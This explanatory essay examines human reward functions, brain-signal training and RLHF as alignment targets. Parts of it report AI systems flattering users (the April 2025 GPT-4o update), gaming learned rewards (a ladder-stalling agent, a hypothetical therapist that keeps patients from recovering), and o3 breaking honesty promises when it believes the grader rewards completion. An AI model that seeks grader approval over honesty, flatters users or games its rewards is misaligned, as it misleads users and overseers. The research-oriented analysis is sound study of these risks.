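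If we used this kind of reward as an alignment target, much of the reward in a person's life would cancel out. Getting hungry subtracts exactly as much reward as the next meal adds, so with fixed goals and no discounting, the total depends only on how far from those goals the person starts and finishes. With discounting, the person who stays close to their goals throughout life gets the most reward. An AI could keep people close to their goals by helping them, or by persuading them to adopt goals they had nearly reached already.

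The obvious objection is that this theory doesn't explain where the goals come from. Evolution supplied a set point for hunger, but not for goals like finishing graduate school. If people adopt such goals because they expect them to be rewarding, we still need a reward function to explain that expectation. Otherwise, the theory needs another explanation for why people adopt them.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, illustrate how odd human goals can be with the example of Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. In their experiment, they asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They then translated the 98 games by hand into short programs that take a record of what a player did and return a score. A program might award a point each time a ball lands in a bin.

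They also built a model that writes new games. A hundred people rated human and machine games on seven qualities, including fun, creativity and how human they seemed. Machine games of the same general types as the human ones did about as well on all seven, while those of unfamiliar types seemed less human and less fun to watch.

This gives the goal theory a precise way to represent goals, since a program can turn almost any aim into a reward. But the experimenters asked for games, so the study doesn't explain why people take up goals unprompted. The ratings of fun may point to an answer, because a game's scoring rule can't explain why it's fun to play. Players may be choosing games by some more basic standard, such as the innate curiosity that Butlin relies on.

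### The case for a reward function

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, has a more developed account of how new things come to matter to people. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* uses the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Nobody is born caring about the Lions, but this fan was born disposed to enjoy displays of athletic skill and the company of family and friends. Watching the Lions provided both, and through what Sripada calls attachment, the team itself became a source of reward signals.

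This differs from Butlin's account, which treats sports and particular friendships as only learned values, and the difference matters for alignment. If attachment can make a team a direct source of reward, it could presumably do the same for a friend. An AI that promoted this kind of reward function would then have some reason to keep an old friend in someone's life, even if a new one could provide just as much pleasant company.

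Sripada supports the idea that people are RL agents partly by pointing to the range of choices researchers have used RL to model, which covers money, bodily movements, attention, working memory and deliberation. Sripada's *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) and *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026) make the case at length. But Sripada also calls it an open empirical question whether people are RL agents, and the recent findings about memory and habit show why success at modelling behaviour isn't enough to settle it.

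A learning system needs some measure of success, and Sripada argues that it can't learn this measure, because it would need another one to learn it by. Adding a higher-level reward function that selects the lower one only moves the problem up a level. If that's right, something in a human learner has to be fixed in advance, but it doesn't have to be a reward function. The habit system in Greenstreet and colleagues' mice, for example, can be described as learning to predict the animal's own actions. An AI that promoted success by that measure would try to make people as predictable as possible, and no one thinks that is what makes a life good.

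An AI that promoted reward would also need to compare different kinds of reward. The 2026 paper defends the view that the brain does this with a common currency, a single scale of value. Critics of this view argue that some routes to action bypass value altogether, and that dissimilar systems don't share a scale. The mice are a good example of the first problem. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* describes two influential ideas in neuroscience, the common currency and the existence of several decision systems, as apparently incompatible.

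The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value on such a scale. The activity of many neurons varies with how much an animal values something, but that doesn't prove that their function is to encode value. This matters because an AI can't add up the reward in a life if the brain only ranks options. Someone might prefer an evening with friends to cake, and cake to a nap, without there being any fact about how many naps equal the evening.

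The evidence for unlearned values is good. The salt-starved rats are a striking example, and it's hard to see how anyone could learn to dislike pain without some unlearned values to start from. The evidence that these values form a single function with a meaningful total is much weaker, and that total is necessary if the target is a life high in reward.

### Training on brain recordings

Even if people have reward functions, an AI developer would have to find out what those functions favour. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes recording people's brain activity while they evaluate a model's outputs and using the recordings in training. Part of the model's reward would then come from activity in human brain regions that respond to reward and value.

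The idea is to add a term to the quantity that RLHF maximises. For a prompt x and an output y, the training would favour outputs with a high value of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here r is the score from a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and B is a number derived from brain activity. The last term penalises the model being trained, π, for moving too far from a reference model, π₀. The weights α and β determine how much the brain signal and the penalty count. Suppose one answer has a rating score of 0.8 and a brain score of 0.2, while another has 0.6 and 0.7. If α is 0.5 and the penalties are equal, the second answer scores higher overall (0.95 to 0.9 before the penalty), despite its lower rating score. Since nobody can scan a rater for every output, a second model would have to predict most of the brain scores.

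Donoso reports no test of this. Earlier researchers had used error signals from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to train robots. The closest work with generative models is Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026). They recorded EEG from ten people, each of whom judged 130 generated images as satisfactory or not. A model trained on the recordings distinguished the two judgements with 80.68% accuracy.

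Zhang and colleagues then connected this decoder to an image generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, another model rewrote the prompt and the generator tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 64.76% to 92.38%, and results improved with all seven generators they tried. But they compared these results with the first images, not with images from prompts rewritten without brain data. Rewriting a prompt several times might help anyway, so we can't tell how much the EEG contributed. The system used the recordings only to decide when to try again, not to train the generator.

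The results also don't show that the brain contains information about preferences that the ratings miss. The decoder was trained on people's own ratings, so it scored best by matching them. Zhang and colleagues also excluded trials in which people changed their minds between two ratings. That made the labels more reliable, but it removed the cases in which a brain recording might have added information.

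Most of the doubts about human reward would also apply to Donoso's proposal. Activity in the ventral striatum might reflect pleasure, wanting or surprise, and each would call for different training. If B measured prediction error, a model that always gave excellent answers would soon get no reward from it, because its users would come to expect them. EEG mainly records the cortex, so measuring activity in the ventral striatum would require raters to lie still in an fMRI scanner. Reducing the activity of several regions to one number also assumes something like the common scale that Hayden and Niv question.

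Even a perfect recording of value would still capture what the rater has learned to value. Nobody has an innate response to a well-organised tax summary. A rater's brain may respond positively to one after years of dealing with bad ones, but the value it assigns is learned, like the value of ice cream in Butlin's account.

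## What training on human feedback measures and produces

Butlin asks which of people's values an AI should promote. The poster doesn't discuss how companies train chatbots, so applying the question to RLHF is a further step. But a system trained on people's judgements of its outputs ends up promoting something about people, so we can ask where this falls among the four classes of valuing.

### From comparisons to scores

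Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically by asking a rater which of two outputs for the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they use RL to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

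The second step turns comparisons into numbers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the widely used Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the rater chose A, the loss for that pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the next adjustment narrows the gap.

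The third step includes the same penalty for drift as Donoso's formula. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough on its scores will produce outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Lambert mentions a bias towards length as one example.

Besides RLHF, developers now also use RL to train language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Lambert associates RLHF mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

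### What a rating expresses

A rating belongs to the first two of Butlin's classes. The rater chooses an output, and the choice usually reflects a judgement that it is better. The rater's reward function presumably helped form that judgement, but so did schooling, work experience and the instructions for the job.

Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise and stop overthinking it, while the other sympathises and suggests a quick practice run and some rest. A rater might prefer the second because it is kinder, because it seems more useful, or because the guidelines call for warmth. Butlin's criterion concerns what is good for the person who holds the values, but a paid rater isn't the one giving the presentation, so the rater's choice may be only a guess about what would be good for somebody else.

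The reward model also combines the preferences of many raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats their ratings as samples from a population, to which developers fit a single score for each output. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, A's fitted score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether everyone mildly prefers A and sometimes picks B by accident, or 60% love A and 40% find it offensive.

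### Means mistaken for ends

IRL can't be relied on to find the reward function behind people's choices either, as the example of grinding coffee suggested. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx argues that it recovers their preferences instead. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu, but a machine might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

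De Font-Reaulx's own account of value shows what the machine has missed. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. Suppose being free of flu is worth 10 to Miriam, having flu is worth 0, and being vaccinated is worth nothing in itself. If she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding flu from 85% to 95%, its value to her is

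0 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.85 × 10) = 1.

Suppose an AI learns a reward function that gives 10 for Miriam's health and 1 for each vaccination she receives. Twenty needless vaccinations would score 20, twice as much as keeping her healthy, but they would be worth nothing to her because they wouldn't reduce her risk any further. The function gives the right value for the first vaccination, but it doesn't represent that this value comes from reducing her risk, so it gives the same value to vaccinations that don't reduce it.

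De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should represent how people's values depend on one another. We do this all the time. For example, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even though we've never observed the cousin's behavior around scorpions, because we assume the cousin cares about health. A machine that reasoned this way could also predict what people would want in situations nobody has faced before. It would need to know what people believe as well as what they do, since someone who picks up a tin of anchovies may think it contains tuna.

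Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments even a very small confusion of means with ends, less obvious than twenty vaccinations, is enough to produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has a waiting state that gives a reward of 0, a preparatory state that gives −1 and a goal that gives a large reward, after which the agent goes back to waiting. If the goal gives 100 and a full circuit takes 100 steps on average, an agent that keeps going round earns (100 − 1)/100, or 0.99 per step. An agent that stops in the preparatory state earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

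Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives 5 for the preparatory state, compared with 100 for the goal. Repeatedly cycling through preparation and the goal then earns an average of 1.05 per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. This happens because the agent can collect the preparatory reward at every step but needs many steps to return to the goal.

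A standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can produce this kind of error. It assumes that people compare only the rewards they see in two short clips of behaviour, but people also consider where each clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, with enough data the fitted function is the value function, shifted by a constant, rather than the reward function. In the earlier food example, the machine would treat the sound as though it were the food.

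Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for gradually longer periods. An AI rewarded for each brief success might keep asking them to resist for only a minute, since a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

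The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. The danger also seems smaller for a chatbot that gets one score for one answer, because it has no preparatory state to stay in. The danger becomes more serious when developers train a system over long conversations or tasks, where it can collect the same small reward repeatedly.

### Approval and benefit

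People can also give high ratings to responses that don't help them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

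OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. But the case resembles that of the woman who reaches for her phone at midnight, because a thumbs-up records what someone liked at that moment, and people can like an answer they would object to if they thought about its effects. These ratings came from users, so replacing paid raters with users doesn't solve the problem.

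In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe several other weaknesses in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and depend on context, and their values conflict. People also have limited attention, can't always check work that needs expertise, and find it hard to reason about what would otherwise have happened. This last weakness is especially relevant to judging benefit. To know whether advice helped, a rater would have to compare what happened after it was given with what would have happened without it, and a rater comparing two answers on a screen sees neither.

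Developers now supplement human ratings with judgements by other language models. A developer can show a model two answers and ask it which is better, or give it a written list of principles to judge by, as in constitutional AI. Lambert reports that many developers have used such judges instead of reward models to create preference data, though the judges tend to do worse than reward models on tests of scoring outputs.

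Written principles can correct some of the faults in ratings. A principle can require an assistant to tell users unwelcome truths, even if users would rate flattery higher. Using principles also brings the training target closer to the role-based standards that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends. But people still have to choose the principles and check that the AI judge applies them properly, and Voudouris and colleagues hold that human judgement remains critical at every stage of alignment training. An AI judge that sees only the text of an answer also can't observe whether the user benefited.

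### Whether reward becomes the goal

Some alignment researchers think a system trained towards these scores may not end up pursuing them. On their view, reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that processing need not have been about reward. They therefore reject the assumption that a system trained with reward will want reward, and will turn to wireheading once it is clever enough.

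If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, its processing at the time mostly concerns rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its dispositions to do things with them. The robot might later learn that pressing a certain button also produces reward. But if it aims at clean rooms by then, pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, and the rooms would stay dirty. People seem to be similar, in that someone who has come to value a friend wants to see the friend, not to receive a reward signal.

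Training should favour a policy of seeking reward, because that policy would earn a lot of reward, but it equally favours anything else that reliably goes with reward, such as putting rubbish in bins. Similarly, natural selection favoured organisms with many descendants, yet most animals have no idea of reproductive fitness and so can't be aiming at it.

This argument is weaker for language models than for simple robots. A language model has learned about graders, tests and RL from its training text, so its reasoning can involve reward from the start of RL, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Working out what the grader will reward is also useful on almost every task, while an interest in rubbish is useful on only a few.

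A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so an experiment has to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by giving models false beliefs in which the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

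The researchers didn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised that as a test. They also needed to give models both the grader's preference and the users', because in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that wanted to please its users could then look as though it was trying to please the grader.

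The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
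|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later version hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

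They also checked the method on models whose targets they already knew. These were versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. In another version, trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

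This is good evidence against the strong claim that RL never makes reward a guide to behaviour. It doesn't show that reward becomes a system's final goal, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other aims. Their tests also covered a narrow range of mostly coding tasks, and the grader in the documents was automated. RLHF might have the same effect, because a reward model is also a kind of grader, but we can't infer how strong the effect would be from an experiment on a capabilities run.

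If RLHF did have this effect, the language model would aim at the reward model's scores, which are a proxy for the raters' ratings, which are themselves a proxy for what is good for users. The language model would then have a reason to look for flaws in those scores, and might also come across them by chance in training.

### Agency, desire and feeling

A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without desiring reward as a person might, and it could desire reward without feeling anything. Butlin's later work helps distinguish these possibilities.

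Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by RL are agents but image classifiers trained on correct labels are not. An RL system's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. RL training also gives an action credit for rewards that come several steps later. The system can therefore learn to do something because of what it leads to, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour. By this standard, RLHF might make a language model an agent even when it writes a single answer, since each word becomes part of the input for the next and the score depends on the whole answer.

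This is a minimal kind of agency. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more, which we might reasonably call acting for reasons.

Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. Chatbots seem to express desires, many AI systems arguably pursue goals, and RL resembles the learning that goes with desire in people and animals. But a system can show one of these signs without another, as a chatbot may say that it prefers one outcome and do nothing to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences of a range of recent language models and their behaviour, although it didn't test the most advanced models. The o3 versions are closer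 to having a desire, because their behaviour changed with their beliefs about how to get a good grade.

Butlin's 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, is about experiences that feel good or bad, like the pain of touching a bruise. Such a state must be conscious and about something present or imagined, such as touching the bruise. It must also motivate an action that amounts to being for or against that thing, such as stopping, or learning not to do it again. More tentatively, Butlin suggests that it must feed into further thinking instead of causing the action directly.

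In simple model-free training, where the system doesn't use a model of its environment, the reward arrives only after the network has processed the input. The reward changes the network's weights and therefore how it handles later inputs, but it can't affect processing that has already finished. Butlin concludes that the system doesn't have an experience that evaluates that input, assuming that any such experience would have to occur during the processing. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot in RLHF if its score arrives only when the answer is complete.

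This doesn't rule out valenced experience in every AI system. Some networks receive their earlier rewards as part of their input, so those rewards can affect what they do next. AlphaGo, the Go program, has a network that evaluates possible future positions during play, when it isn't receiving rewards. Butlin therefore sees no reason to think a system must still be in RL training to have such experiences, though it would have to be conscious. Researchers have found evaluative representations in language models too, and Butlin thinks these come more from modelling personas than from RL. If so, a chatbot's apparent pleasure at a compliment comes more from the human writing it learned from than from the scores its answers received in training.
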